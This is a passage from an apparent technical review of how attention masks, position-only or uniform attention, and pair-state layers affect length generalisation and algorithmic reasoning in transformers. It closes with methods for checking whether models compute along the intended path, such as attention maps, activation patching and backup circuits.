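where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. If an open link has $M_j = 20$, the last factor is about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. If a closed link has $M_j = -20$, that factor is close to 1, but the link's own attention weight is nearly zero. In both cases, training gets almost no signal to change the entry. The corresponding formula for a key has $q/\sqrt{d}$ in place of $\sigma(-M_j)$, and this factor doesn't shrink when a link is wide open.

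The researchers acknowledge that small gradients aren't a full explanation. They trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales gradients, so even a small gradient can produce a step of ordinary size. The distance an entry has to move probably matters too. Adam rarely changes a number by much more than the learning rate in one step, and the learning rate here was at most 0.001, so an entry would need roughly 20,000 steps in the same direction to get from −20 to 0. A score can change faster because it depends on many weights, whose small changes can add up.

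### How much of the answer does a mask give away?

The gains come from the designer's knowledge, not from the extra parameters. Models with learnable masks that started with random values or all zeros scored 0% on the withheld parity cases, the same as models with no mask. A fixed mask with the right pattern gave perfect results in four of five runs and failed completely in the other.

The parity mask shows which two of the 15 bits matter, but the ordinary transformers had found those bits without it, and the wrong rule, $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, uses the same two. The mask doesn't supply the answer for the withheld case either, so it isn't obvious why it should lead a model to learn a product rather than a sum. Ma and colleagues explain this only loosely, arguing that the other bits could disturb the prediction.

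The majority mask builds in more knowledge of the task. The researchers worked out the lower-degree rule that fits the training data, saw that it contains products of pairs of bits, and blocked attention between different tokens to make those products harder to form. The model could still use the correct method, which is to add up the bits and take the sign of the total. The researchers therefore had to know both the right rule and the wrong one that a transformer would otherwise prefer. They call their reliance on such knowledge "an oracle assumption" and note that the right mask for language is less clear.

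For images, a designer has only a rough idea of what the mask should be, such as that neighbouring patches matter most. A rough mask is more useful if training can correct it. On CIFAR-100, a standard image-classification test, accuracy was 77.3% without a mask, 79.8% with a fixed mask of this kind and 82.1% with a learnable one. On ImageNet-100, the corresponding figures were 83.5%, 83.9% and 85.8%.

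The pattern can also come from a trained model. In *From Interpolation to Extrapolation*, Duan, Shi and Xu (2023) started with hand-built masks that let each token see only a small window. With these masks and position numbers that repeat in a cycle, models trained mostly on numbers of up to six digits reached 100% accuracy at 60 digits. The tasks included addition and parity, and the parity model wrote out a running result after each bit.

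Duan and colleagues then automated the design. They trained an ordinary transformer until it was nearly perfect on short numbers and averaged its attention scores over many examples. The strong links lay along diagonal or vertical lines in the table of scores, since each output digit, for example, depends on the input digits in its own column. The procedure keeps the strongest lines, extends them to a larger table and blocks all other links. A new model trained on the same short numbers with this mask got 99.8% of 60-digit additions right, while the ordinary transformer scored zero at ten digits.

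The designer must still assume that the pattern follows straight lines and choose how strong a line must be to count. The method also requires an ordinary model that already solves the short problems well, so it didn't work for parity. Position coupling has since given good length generalisation on addition without a mask.

### Does the mask help by hiding or by informing?

A mask hides some tokens and also indicates which of the others are relevant. Marincat (2026), in *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn*, tried to separate these effects in a system that runs a small language model four times in a row. The first run receives a starting number, and each later run receives a description of one operation, such as "multiply by 5, add 6 and keep the remainder after division by 17". Each run passes two vectors to the next. If the second and third runs receive that operation and the fourth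 receives "multiply by 3 and add 12", a starting value of 2 becomes 16, then 1, then 15.

The mask limited each run to reading its own piece of the program, the shared question and the incoming vectors. Without it, each run could read the whole program. The researcher trained twelve systems with the mask and twelve without, then tested them on new sequences of familiar operations. Random guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

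| What each run could read | Two operations | Three operations |
|---|---|---|
| Its own piece | 100% | 100% |
| The whole program | 12% | 8% |
| The whole program, with each piece labelled "mine" or "other" | 15% | 14% |
| Its own labelled piece, with filler in place of the others | 94% | 95% |

The table gives median accuracies. Eight of the twelve unmasked, unlabelled systems learned at least 90% of the training programs, yet scored below 20% on new ones. They apparently memorised whole programs instead of learning to carry out one operation at a time.

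The labels were meant to test whether it is enough to know which piece to use, but that question is still open because the systems had not learned to use the labels. When Marincat rearranged the labels, the answers didn't change to match. The labels were unnecessary in training because each run's own piece was always in the same place.

The filler results are more informative. The model could still attend everywhere, but filler replaced the other pieces of the program, and seven of the twelve systems generalised well. This suggests that much of the mask's benefit comes from hiding the rest of the program, so that the model can't memorise the whole. The evidence isn't conclusive, because filler is easy to recognise and so also shows the model which text is relevant. The comparisons that Marincat had registered in advance to separate these explanations were inconclusive, and all the results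 come from a single set of arithmetic operations.

### Moving information one edge at a time

If the input is a graph, its edges can serve as the mask. The designer then needs to know only that the solution can follow edges, not the answer or which nodes are relevant. Hung-Hsuan Chen used such a mask in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, the source of the reachability results mentioned earlier. After training on one to five hops, the looped model had perfect accuracy up to eight hops if it ran at least one step per hop, but at ten hops it performed at chance even with 20 steps.

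With the mask, every hop takes a step, which isn't necessary in principle. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) proves that a one-layer looped transformer with all-to-all attention can decide whether one node in a graph can be reached from another in a number of loops that grows logarithmically with the graph's size. The transformer joins known paths into longer ones, as in the earlier route-finding example, so three doublings cover the eight hops that take eight steps with Chen's mask. The proof relies on hand-set weights, a special threshold operation and states that grow with the number of nodes, so it doesn't show that training would find this method.

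Chen tested the same basic design without a mask on two tasks. One was the Boolean task from the previous section, where the model trained on up to eight levels and was still more than 90% accurate at 14.

The other task used shuffled sentences such as "Alice is the parent of Bob", mixed with irrelevant ones. The model had to judge whether a stated relation between two people was correct. Each link went up or down one generation, so the model had to follow the chain and keep track of the net number of generations. After training on chains of two to five links, its accuracy was about 82% at five links with 12 steps. Accuracy stayed above 66% at six and seven links but was close to chance by nine.

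### Are strong constraints exact but brittle?

Chen interprets these results as a trade-off. A strong constraint gives exact answers up to some limit and then fails abruptly, while a weaker one gives less exact answers that get worse gradually. Because of the hard mask, the model fails if it runs one step too few, and training cannot change this.

The mask is a less likely cause of the failure at ten hops, because it lets information travel ten edges in ten steps, and wider models with the same mask did better. When Chen doubled the length of each state from 128 to 256 numbers, accuracy at ten hops rose to 84% on average. With 384 numbers, it was between 88% and 100% in all five runs. (These models received feedback only on their final answer, which turns out to matter.) None of them could solve 12 hops, so there was still a limit, but it depended on the model's capacity as well as on the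 constraint.

Errors also affect the three tasks differently. A model that loses track of one hop in a graph may have no information about whether the path continues. In a Boolean expression, an error deep inside often doesn't change the result, because "false and …" is false whatever comes next. This alone could make accuracy decline gradually. In the family task, every link is another chance to pick the wrong person. If a model gets each link right with a probability of 0.9, it gets a whole chain of five right about 59% of the time and a chain of nine about 39%, not counting lucky guesses.

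Other differences also make the comparison less direct. The graph model was half as wide as the other two and trained with five to eight steps, while the Boolean model trained with four to 16. Relative to their training depths, they reached about equally far: the graph model trained on up to five hops and reached eight, while the Boolean model trained on up to eight levels and reached 14. An ordinary transformer with a fixed number of layers and over six times as many parameters averaged 97% on the deeper Boolean problems, slightly more than the looped model's 95%. On longer graph problems, the ordinary transformer got only one hop beyond its training range, so the Boolean task may simply be easier to extend.

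A fair test would change only the mask and keep the task and model the same. Marincat's experiment comes close, and its unmasked systems failed on new combinations of the same length as those in training, rather than losing accuracy gradually. So there is little support so far for the idea that strong constraints are inherently brittle, although a hard mask clearly sets a minimum number of steps.

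### Attention that depends only on position

Some algorithms move data along the same paths whatever the input. For example, one can find the smallest of four numbers by comparing the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and then the smaller number from each pair.

Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and colleagues (2024), in *Positional Attention*, built this property into a transformer. The model computes queries and keys from a table of position vectors $P$ instead of from the token states:

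$$A = \text{softmax}\left((P W_Q)(P W_K)^\top\right)$$

The values still come from the states. No link is masked, and each layer can learn its own attention pattern, but that pattern is the same for all inputs of a given length.

This restriction requires more layers. The design can provably use $2R\lceil \log_2 N \rceil$ layers to imitate a standard model of parallel computing in which $N$ machines exchange messages for $R$ rounds. With 16 machines, that is eight layers per round. Messages whose destinations depend on the data must pass through a fixed network of relays. An ordinary transformer can approximate the smallest of $n$ numbers in one layer, though its accuracy depends on how sharply the softmax concentrates on the right number. The positional transformer needs about $\log_2 n$ layers but can find the minimum exactly.

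The experiments trained both kinds of transformer on lists of numbers between −2 and 2, then tested them on wider ranges. The models had to sort each list or compute running sums, minima, medians and similar quantities. As the range widened, the positional transformer's error grew much less than the ordinary transformer's. This is probably because larger numbers change the scores in ordinary attention and can send information along the wrong links, whereas the positional pattern doesn't depend on the numbers. The position vectors were fixed, so the model couldn't take longer lists and the experiments didn't test length generalisation.

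The same restriction is a handicap when the tokens a model should attend to depend on the content. In one such task, the model finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, moves to the token that followed it, and repeats this up to three times. Ordinary transformers with three layers had almost no error on sequences like those in training. The positional transformers generally did worse and needed more layers. Both kinds did poorly on letters that had not appeared in training. Back de Luca and colleagues suggest that suitable weights exist for the positional version but are hard to find through training.

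### Giving every token the same weight

Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, went further and fixed every attention weight at the same value. The experiments concern grokking, in which a model fits its training data early but starts to answer new cases correctly only after much more training. A one-layer transformer learned to add two numbers and take the remainder after division by 113, training on 30% of the possible pairs.

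With ordinary attention, the model took 54,160 passes through the data on average to generalise, or 7,800 at a higher learning rate. Uniform attention gave each of the three input tokens (the two numbers and an equals sign) a fixed weight of one third. Accuracy on new pairs then rose alongside training accuracy, without the usual delay, and reached 100% in all ten runs. Addition gives the same result in either order, so an equal mixture of the two numbers keeps the information the model needs. The runs with uniform attention also used a different optimiser setting, so the size of the speed-up is less certain than its existence.

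Yildirim then used a task in which order matters: combining two rearrangements of five objects. For example, swapping the first and second objects and then the second and third gives a different result from making those swaps in the opposite order. Standard models with uniform attention still reached about 99% accuracy, but they learned no faster than with ordinary attention. Uniform attention weights its inputs equally, so information about the order must have come from the token states.

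Restricting the states themselves had a larger effect. When Yildirim forced every state to have the same length, the model learned modular addition in about 2,400 passes instead of 54,160, at the same learning rate. On the rearrangements, the same restriction prevented generalisation in every run, while models without it generalised in eight of ten.

These experiments suggest that a constraint helps if it rules out ways of fitting the data that the task doesn't need, and can hurt if it rules out the solution. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026), by Teney, Jiang and colleagues, searched for architectures suited to individual tasks, then tried each one on other tasks to test how specific the match was. Improvements found on one natural-language dataset could carry over to others, even when the text was tokenised differently, unlike improvements found on algorithmic tasks.

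## What changes when attention links pairs of items?

Masks and fixed patterns limit where information can go, but every token still has a single state. A model that keeps a state for each pair of tokens can directly store a relation such as "a road runs from town A to town B" and combine it with another relation that shares one of the towns.

### Two facts that share a middle item

To find the town nearest to a starting point, a model can score each town separately and pick the best. Separate scores aren't enough to decide whether two roads lead from $a$ to $b$ through some middle town $k$, because there can be many roads out of $a$ and many into $b$ without any of them meeting.

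Family relations work the same way. If $x$ is the mother of $z$ and $z$ is the mother of $y$, then $x$ is the grandmother of $y$, and both facts must concern the same $z$. Bergen, O'Donnell and Bahdanau (2021), in *Systematic Generalization with Edge Transformers*, point out that an ordinary transformer has to store both the kind of relation and the identity of the other person in one person's state. They suspect this makes general rules harder to learn. *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (2023) gives a theoretical example, a three-way matching task that is hard for standard attention but solvable with attention that scores three tokens together.

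A map with four towns shows how pair states help. Suppose that one-way roads run from A to B (2 km), from B to C (3 km), from C to D (1 km) and directly from A to D (9 km). A table holds the shortest distance known so far for each pair, and every loop updates the whole table:

$$D_{\text{new}}(a,b) = \min\Big\{D(a,b),\; \min_k\big[D(a,k) + D(k,b)\big]\Big\}$$

| Pair | Start | After loop 1 | After loop 2 |
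|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B to C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C to D | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A to C | – | 5 (through B) | 5 |
| B to D | – | 4 (through C) | 4 |
| A to D | 9 | 9 | 6 (through B or C) |

The distance from A to D can't improve in the first loop, because the table doesn't yet contain a distance from B to D or from A to C. By the second loop the table contains both, so the three-road route replaces the direct road.

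The Floyd–Warshall algorithm, a textbook method for finding shortest paths, uses the same kind of update but introduces one middle town at a time, so it needs only one pass through the list of towns. Trying all middle towns at once takes several loops. After $L$ loops, the table covers every route of up to $2^L$ roads, because each one splits into two halves that the previous loop already covered. With 64 towns, no shortest route has more than 63 roads, so six loops are enough. Under a mask that moves information one edge at a time, a 63-road route would take 63 steps.

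### From the Edge Transformer to FloydNet

Bergen and colleagues' Edge Transformer replaces the fixed formula with learned attention. If $x_{ab}$ is the state of the pair $(a,b)$, the score of a middle item $k$ and the information it contributes are

$$s_{akb} = \frac{(W_Q x_{ak}) \cdot (W_K x_{kb})}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad v_{akb} = (V_1 x_{ak}) \odot (V_2 x_{kb})$$

For each $k$, the score and the value both depend on the pairs $(a,k)$ and $(k,b)$. A softmax over all $k$ turns the scores into weights, and the pair $(a,b)$ receives the weighted average of the values.

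CLUTRR is a benchmark in which a model has to work out how two people are related from a chain of stated family relations. The Edge Transformer was tested on a version that supplies these relations as a graph. It was right on 92.1% of chains of ten relations after training on chains of two to four, and on 58.1% after training on chains of two and three only. These figures fell to 75.2% and 30.7% when the value came from one leg alone, so the model generalises much better to longer chains when it combines the two legs.

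The Edge Transformer's advantage on language varied by task. On the hardest version of a grammatical parsing test, it parsed 89.1% of questions without error, against 59.4% for a looped transformer with ordinary attention. With separate weights for each layer, the Edge Transformer's score fell to 37.2%. On translating such questions into database queries, it scored 24.7% and the looped transformer 21.3%. *Towards Principled Graph Transformers* (2024) traced the Edge Transformer's expressive power to its three-way form of attention.

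In *FloydNet* (2026), Yu, Zeng and Ye changed how the middle items compete. The query comes from the pair that is being updated, and the key combines both legs:

$$s_{akb} = \frac{(W_Q x_{ab}) \cdot (W_1 x_{ak} + W_2 x_{kb})}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The state a pair already stores can therefore affect which middle items it draws on. The network learns how to combine two legs instead of adding their distances, and it doesn't have to carry out the Floyd–Warshall algorithm. It also starts with a state for every pair, whether or not a road connects them. Its $L$ layers therefore correspond to routes of up to $2^L$ roads only if a mask removes the missing roads.

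FloydNet averaged 96.64% on CLRS-30, a benchmark of thirty textbook algorithms, compared with 80.13% for the Edge Transformer. Part of this gain comes from data, because FloydNet trained on newly generated examples throughout and averaged 90.13% when the training set was fixed. Ten of its thirty scores come from models trained on hints about the algorithm's intermediate states. With hints, accuracy rose from 75% to 100% on depth-first search but fell from 94% to 25% on binary search. The effect of the hints is hard to isolate because they take up memory, so the models trained with them had 8 layers, while those trained without them had 32 to 80.

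The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of towns, is a harder test. Yu and colleagues trained FloydNet on problems with up to 100 towns and random travel costs, then tested it on problems with 101 to 200 towns. With ten attempts per problem, it found an optimal trip in 99.8% of cases, compared with 38.8% for a standard search heuristic. When the costs were distances on a flat map, which the heuristic can exploit, the two did about equally well.

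### Three sources of error on larger inputs

FloydNet still applies a softmax to the middle items, whose number grows with the input. Mohsenvand kept the pair states but changed how the layer uses the candidates. His design addresses three kinds of error, which he first measured separately.

One is dispersion. On a map of 49 towns, a softmax over the routes between two towns gave an average length of 7.4 roads, which no route has. The shortest route had 6 roads, and the five towns along it tied as the best middle town. Mohsenvand's remedy is to keep only the best score and the number of candidates that tie for it. These are the two quantities that survive when the softmax temperature $T$ falls to zero:

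$$Z_T = \sum_k e^{s_k/T}, \qquad T \log Z_T \to s^*, \qquad Z_T\, e^{-s^*/T} \to g^*$$

Here $s^*$ is the best score and $g^*$ is the number of options that share it. In the four-town example, if a route's score is minus its length, the routes from A to D through B and through C both score −6, so the layer keeps $s^* = -6$ and $g^* = 2$.

Mohsenvand tried this on six layers that had learned the card game SET with 8 cards on the table. On tables of 364 cards, the layers averaged 72.0% using a softmax and 99.8% when the same weights used only the best score and any scores tied with it.

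A sharper choice doesn't correct small errors in the scores, a problem that Mohsenvand calls a failure of resolution. In his softmax networks for finding the item with the highest priority, each class of item had its own error, and these errors differed by 0.002 to 0.006 of the priority range. The top two priorities are typically about 0.059 apart in a set of 16 random items, but only about 0.00025 apart in a set of 4,096, which is less than the differences in error. Even when only the top score counted, the networks were right on 36.3% of the larger sets.

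The remedy is to compare numbers inside the layer, where no learned score can reorder them, and to count candidates that pass yes-or-no tests. For each pair, channel $\ell$ computes

$$N_\ell(a,b) = \sum_k A_\ell(a,k)\,B_\ell(k,b)$$

where the learned tests $A_\ell$ and $B_\ell$ are each 0 or 1. The layer compares the counts from two channels and passes on two bits, one for "more" and one for "the same". Suppose that one channel counts two-road routes from $a$ to $b$ and another counts routes back. For A and C on the four-town map, the counts are 1 and 0, so the "more" bit is 1 and the "same" bit is 0.

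The remaining kind, carried error, arises when a looped model passes real numbers from one loop to the next. Mohsenvand measured it on depth-first search, where the model must name each node's parent, the node from which the search first reached it. At the depths seen in training, the correct parent's score led by about 15. At greater depths, the lead fell to between 4.4 and −0.6, and a negative lead means the model names the wrong parent. The remedy is to rebuild the state in every loop from the original input and the bits found so far, so that small errors don't accumulate.

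He illustrated the difference on a map of 250 towns, the farthest 63 roads from the start. After training on routes of at most 15 roads, models had to predict the previous town on the best route to each town. Three models that rebuilt their state were correct for all 250 towns from loop 63 on. Three that carried their state were correct for 58, 27 and 137 towns at loop 71. The comparison somewhat favours the models that rebuilt their state, because they add up route lengths by a fixed rule instead of having to learn one. Those models also extended their routes by only one road per loop, although the design allows route length to double each loop.

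### Finding the largest item and running textbook algorithms

Mohsenvand trained the network to find the highest-priority item in sets of 5 to 16 items. With the remedies in place, its accuracy on sets of up to 16,384 items rose to at least 99.95% in each of ten runs. It made errors only on sets where the top two priorities were equal to within the computer's numerical precision.

The task is easier in this form because the network receives exact comparisons and only has to pick the item that no other item beats. But a control network with the same comparisons and a soft count fell to 42% accuracy at 4,096 items. When Mohsenvand kept the control's trained weights but switched to exact counting, it was right on at least 99.96% of sets at every size. The control had learned the right comparisons, and its errors came from the averaging in the soft count.

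He used two versions of the layer on CLRS-30. The exact version applies all three remedies. The mixed version counts and compares in half of its channels and stores a real number for the best candidate in the other half. Its state also carries over from loop to loop. All the models in the table were trained on at most 16 items and tested on 64.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Edge Transformer | 80.13% |
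| FloydNet without hints | 94.81% |
| FloydNet, published scores (ten with hints) | 96.64% |
| Mixed version, one model per task | 97.04% |
| Mixed version, one model for all thirty tasks | 97.20% |
| Exact or mixed version, chosen per task | 97.98% |
| The same, with every choice as first registered | 94.77% |

Mohsenvand recorded the settings in advance but, after seeing results, changed those for depth-first search, topological sort, strongly connected components, task scheduling and quickselect. Quickselect, which finds the median of a list, accounts for most of the gap between 94.77% and 97.98%. On that task, the registered exact version scored 16% and its mixed replacement scored almost 100%. The 97.98% is therefore better evidence of how well the design can perform than of how well it would do on an unfamiliar task.

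The 97.20% is more reliable, but earlier results on the test inputs had also influenced that model. For example, it receives task-scheduling deadlines as fractions of the input size, and it runs longer on depth-first search than on the other tasks. On newly generated test inputs it averaged 97.06%. Its lead over FloydNet's published average is small, but it used no hints, and it leads FloydNet without hints by 2.4 points.

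Neither comparison isolates the effect of pair states. To isolate it, Mohsenvand ran the exact layer with one state per item instead of one per pair. In this single run, accuracy was within half a percentage point of the pair-state version on twelve tasks, including sorting, searching and shortest paths from one starting node. On the other eighteen, including shortest paths between all pairs, string matching and geometry, it averaged 61%, against 97% with pair states. An algorithm that never has to combine two relations through a third item gains little from pair states.

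General-purpose models can also solve these problems by writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 63 of 64 questions exactly on eight of the algorithms, with 64 items each. It wrote about 3,800 to 23,600 tokens per answer on the graph tasks, while Mohsenvand's layer took 90 milliseconds per answer on a laptop.

### What pairs can and cannot decide

Mohsenvand also trained the exact layer on 2-SAT, where the task is to decide whether a set of constraints has a solution. Each constraint requires at least one of two conditions to hold. A contradiction may appear only after a long chain of implications. The layer can shorten this chain by joining two implications that share a variable.

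Three models trained on problems with at most 16 variables made only one error between them on test problems with 500 variables. The hardest contradictions were 256 to 511 implications deep, yet 10 to 12 loops were enough, so here the layer did learn to double its reach with each loop. The models succeeded because training tightly limited the number of loops. A similar run with a looser limit scored 68% at 500 variables, where guessing would give 50%.

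The layer cannot always tell whether a system of parity equations has a solution. Suppose that $x + y + z$ must be even, with each variable 0 or 1. Every combination of $x$ and $y$ is still possible, because $z$ can make up the difference, so checking pairs of variables rules nothing out. Mohsenvand proves that, without position numbers to tell the variables apart, any pair-state network of this kind must give the same answer for some solvable and unsolvable systems, whatever its weights and however many loops it runs. In his tests, the layer's outputs on such systems were identical after every loop. Training still failed when he supplied positions. School algebra solves these systems easily by eliminating one variable at a time.

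Keeping states for larger groups of nodes lets a network distinguish more graphs. Yu and colleagues tested this on 400 pairs of graphs designed to be hard to tell apart. FloydNet distinguished 67.5% of the pairs with a state for every pair of nodes, 95.0% with a state for every triple and 99.8% with a state for every group of four. Each node added to the group size multiplies the computation by roughly the number of nodes in the graph.

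### Family stories in ordinary language

A pair layer can also work with a language model that reads the text. Mohsenvand used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to read CLUTRR's stories without changing the model's weights. For each pair of people named near each other, the model output a relation, and the pair layer combined these relations into an answer. The layer was trained on stories with two to four relations and tested on stories with up to ten.

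| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Language model alone, reasoning step by step | 33.3% |
| With the pair layer, relations as yes-or-no bits | 34.6% |
| With the pair layer, relations weighted by confidence | 56.5% |
| The same, with a trained link between the two | 64.6% |

The yes-or-no bits worked well on algorithms but were almost useless here. The language model identified 88.6% of the stated relations correctly, but also assigned a relation to 31% of the pairs that the story didn't relate. A wrong bit spreads to other pairs, and better evidence cannot outweigh it.

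Mohsenvand therefore gave each relation a penalty of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the language model's confidence, and had the layer choose the answer with the lowest total penalty. For two relations with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, the total is 0.105 + 0.223 = 0.328, which corresponds to their joint probability of 0.72. The last row of the table adds a small map from the language model's internal state to the relations, trained only on the stories' answers. The map named fewer of the stated relations correctly than the language model did, at most 79%. It used some relation names as codes without their usual meanings, which the pair layer could combine into the right answer.

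The 64.6% result is higher than the 57.6 to 61.9% that Mohsenvand cites for GPT-4o without hand-written rules, but lower than the 73.2% for GPT-5, the best frontier reasoning model in his comparison. GPT-5 is older than GPT-6 Astra.

The main obstacle is reading the relations from the stories. When the layer received the correct relations as a graph, it was right on 1,039 of 1,048 stories, including every story with five or more relations. However, four earlier versions of the training method were tested on the same stories before the final one was chosen.

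The yes-or-no bits worked on simpler sentences, such as "Maria Lopez is the mother of Tom Baker". After training on at most 16 statements, the layer answered every test question about ancestors correctly with up to 1,000 statements, where the language model alone did no better than guessing. Each trained layer amounts to a finite table, and Mohsenvand used these tables to prove that all 23 layers that had learned such tasks are correct at every length. The proof assumes that the language model reads the sentences correctly and that nobody is their own ancestor.

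### The cost of a third item

The computation in a pair layer grows with the cube of the number of items, so doubling the input multiplies it by eight. For a text of 1,000 tokens, each loop would examine a billion combinations of a pair with a third token. In 2021, Bergen and colleagues could train on inputs of about a hundred items. Yu and colleagues later wrote a program that avoids storing every combination. With 256 items, their original program took 61.5 times as long and used 31.6 times as much memory as the new one. The number of combinations still grows with the cube of the number of items.

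One way to limit the computing resources needed is to keep pair states only for the most important items, as Bergen and colleagues suggested. Mohsenvand's system does this with the stories by applying the layer to the people in them instead of to every word.

A model can also keep one state per token but let each token attend to two others at once. In *Fast and Simplex*, Roy, Chou and colleagues (2025) found that language models with this kind of attention did better on mathematics, coding, reasoning and logic than ordinary models of similar size trained on the same number of tokens. *Beyond Pairwise Attention* (2026) runs three-way attention alongside the ordinary kind and combines the two with a small network.

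The computation for full three-way attention also grows with the cube of the sequence length. *Linearized 2-Simplicial Attention* (Das, Gupta and Gupta, 2026) reduced this to quadratic growth by approximating the sum over one of the two other tokens with a fixed-size memory. After training on 15 billion tokens, the paper's language model had a validation loss of 2.32, against 2.35 for a comparable model without three-way attention. The gain was modest, and few predictions in the text used depend on joining two facts through a third.

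## Does a constrained model compute along the intended path?

A correct answer doesn't show how a model reached it, as in the ListOps example, where pooling all the digits happened to give the right result. It helps to distinguish three claims about a constrained model: that its design lets information travel along a certain path, that the trained model uses that path, and that no shortcut contributes to its answers.

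A model's design alone determines whether the intended path exists. A hard mask fixes which tokens can exchange information and how many steps a message needs. Whether the trained model uses that path depends on its learned weights, which researchers have studied through attention visualisations, interventions and proofs.

### Attention maps

An attention map shows how much weight a head gave to each token. Under a hard mask, the zeros in the map are reliable because a masked link carries nothing. The positive weights are harder to interpret because token $i$ receives $\alpha_{ij} v_j$ from token $j$, which also depends on the size of the value $v_j$. A weight of 0.01 on a value of length 100 contributes twice as much as a weight of 0.1 on a value of length 5.

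*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews the early evidence against relying too heavily on attention maps to explain a model's predictions. In 2019, Jain and Wallace found that very different attention patterns could produce identical predictions. Serrano and Smith found that removing heavily attended tokens often changed little, while removing lightly attended ones sometimes ruined the result. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that such findings don't fully rule out attention as an explanation. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) describes the question as still contested and notes that most of this work used text classifiers, not models that generate text from left to right.

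A newer example comes from number theory. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained a two-layer transformer to sort elliptic curves (a type of equation) into two classes, using 128 numbers computed from each curve. To measure how much each number mattered, Konda ran the model on a curve from each class, copied the state at one position from the first run into the second, and computed

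$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{patched output} - \text{original output}}{\text{output on the other curve} - \text{original output}}$$

An effect of 0 means the copied state did not change the output, and an effect of 1 means it changed the output to match the other curve's. Position 31 had the largest effect, 0.034, but received less than 1% of the weight in the attention head Konda lists. Position 11 received the most weight, about 10%, but had an effect below 0.01. The map was a poor guide to which primes mattered, though it was accurate about the broad pattern, since 198 of 200 first-layer heads across 50 trained models favoured prime-numbered positions.

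### Brackets without a visible stack

For nested brackets, the intended path is well known. At a closing bracket, the model should attend to the last opening bracket that is still unmatched, which a program would find with a stack. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that a two-layer transformer can solve this task at any length while giving every visible token the same attention weight.

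The trick is cancellation. The first layer records each bracket's type and depth. The second layer adds up contributions from all the tokens, and the contributions of a matched pair cancel:

$$u(\text{open}) + u(\text{close}) = 0$$

After "( [ ]", the square brackets cancel out in the sum and only the round one remains, so the next closing bracket must be ")". The model then rescales the result so that the number of earlier matched pairs doesn't matter. Its attention map is uniform and so contains no information about the brackets, although the model handles them perfectly.

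Ordinary training doesn't reliably produce the stack-like pattern either. Wen and colleagues trained small models on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, and all of them were at least 97% accurate on similar strings. But most of their attention maps didn't look like a stack, and the maps varied with the random starting weights. The average squared difference between two maps was about 2.2, compared with 2.85 for random maps.

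Fixing the first layer so that it passed on only type and depth reduced the difference to 0.24 in one version. A constraint can therefore make the learned pattern more repeatable, but other encodings of the same information led to different maps, most of which were still not stack-like.

### Removing and swapping parts

Researchers intervene on a model by changing something inside it and measuring the effect on its answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish necessity from sufficiency in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how neural networks work internally. Researchers test necessity by removing a part of the model (ablation) and sufficiency by copying in a state from another run (patching).

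Swapping internal states between two runs can expose a shortcut in ListOps. Suppose a model seems to store the inner result, 9, in the MAX column of [MED 4 8 5 [MAX 8 4 9]]. An experimenter replaces that column's state with the one from a run on [MED 4 8 5 [MIN 8 4 9]], where the inner result is 4. The answer should change from 6 to 4 if the outer step reads this column, but stay at 6 if the model pools the digits. Such a swap is much stronger evidence of how the model computes its answer than the Neural Data Router's pictures of gates opening from the inside out.

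Causal abstraction extends the idea to a whole algorithm. The experimenter matches each variable in the algorithm to some part of the network, then checks that changing the variable has the same effect on the output as changing the matching part. But more than one explanation can pass every check. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to test every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

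A program can compute the exclusive or of two inputs as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Researchers tested both algorithms as explanations of a network and found that each matched it perfectly in several places. Many different subnetworks also reproduced the network's behaviour without error. These networks weren't transformers, but the result shows that a perfect score on such tests can't establish that a model uses one path and no other. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) accordingly treats causal abstraction as necessary but not sufficient for a valid interpretation.

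### Backup circuits

Ablation can also mislead when either of two heads can do a job. Removing one changes nothing because the other compensates, so an experimenter may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the removed head. McGrath and colleagues named this compensation the Hydra effect in 2023.

Kerce (2026), in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, tried to train a model in which fewer backups form. The design has three parts:

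- Each token has two streams that add up to its state. One holds the token's identity and never changes, and the other starts at zero and collects context. Freezing the first stream leaves fewer places to store redundant information.
- A learned gate between 0 and 1 scales the output of each attention head, which encourages heads to specialise.
- Every layer must predict the next token, so each gets its own training signal and can't leave all the work to later layers.

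With $\ell$ numbering the six layers from 0 to 5, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{5} + 0.1 \sum_{\ell=0}^{4} \frac{\ell+1}{6}\,\mathcal{L}_\ell$$

The control model had the same streams, gates and training data, but only its last layer received a training signal. Kerce set the output of two heads in the last layer to zero and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. "Entity" heads seemed to track names and things, and "anchor" heads seemed to attend to grammatical markers.

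| Task | Heads removed | Signal at every layer | Signal at the last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping capital letters (8 cases) | Entity | −11.4% | −2.1% |
| Choosing "he" or "she" (16 cases) | Anchor | −2.0% | −0.3% |
| Resolving ambiguous pronouns (50 cases) | Entity | +1.15% | +0.05% |

Kerce describes these effects as 5 to 23 times larger than in the control. The 23 comes from the last row, where the uncertainty intervals of both averages include zero, so that ratio means little. The difference in spread across individual cases is more informative. The standard deviation of the effect was 6.32% in the model with a signal at every layer and 0.63% in the control. Kerce interprets the wide spread as a sign that backups no longer hide which cases depend on these heads.

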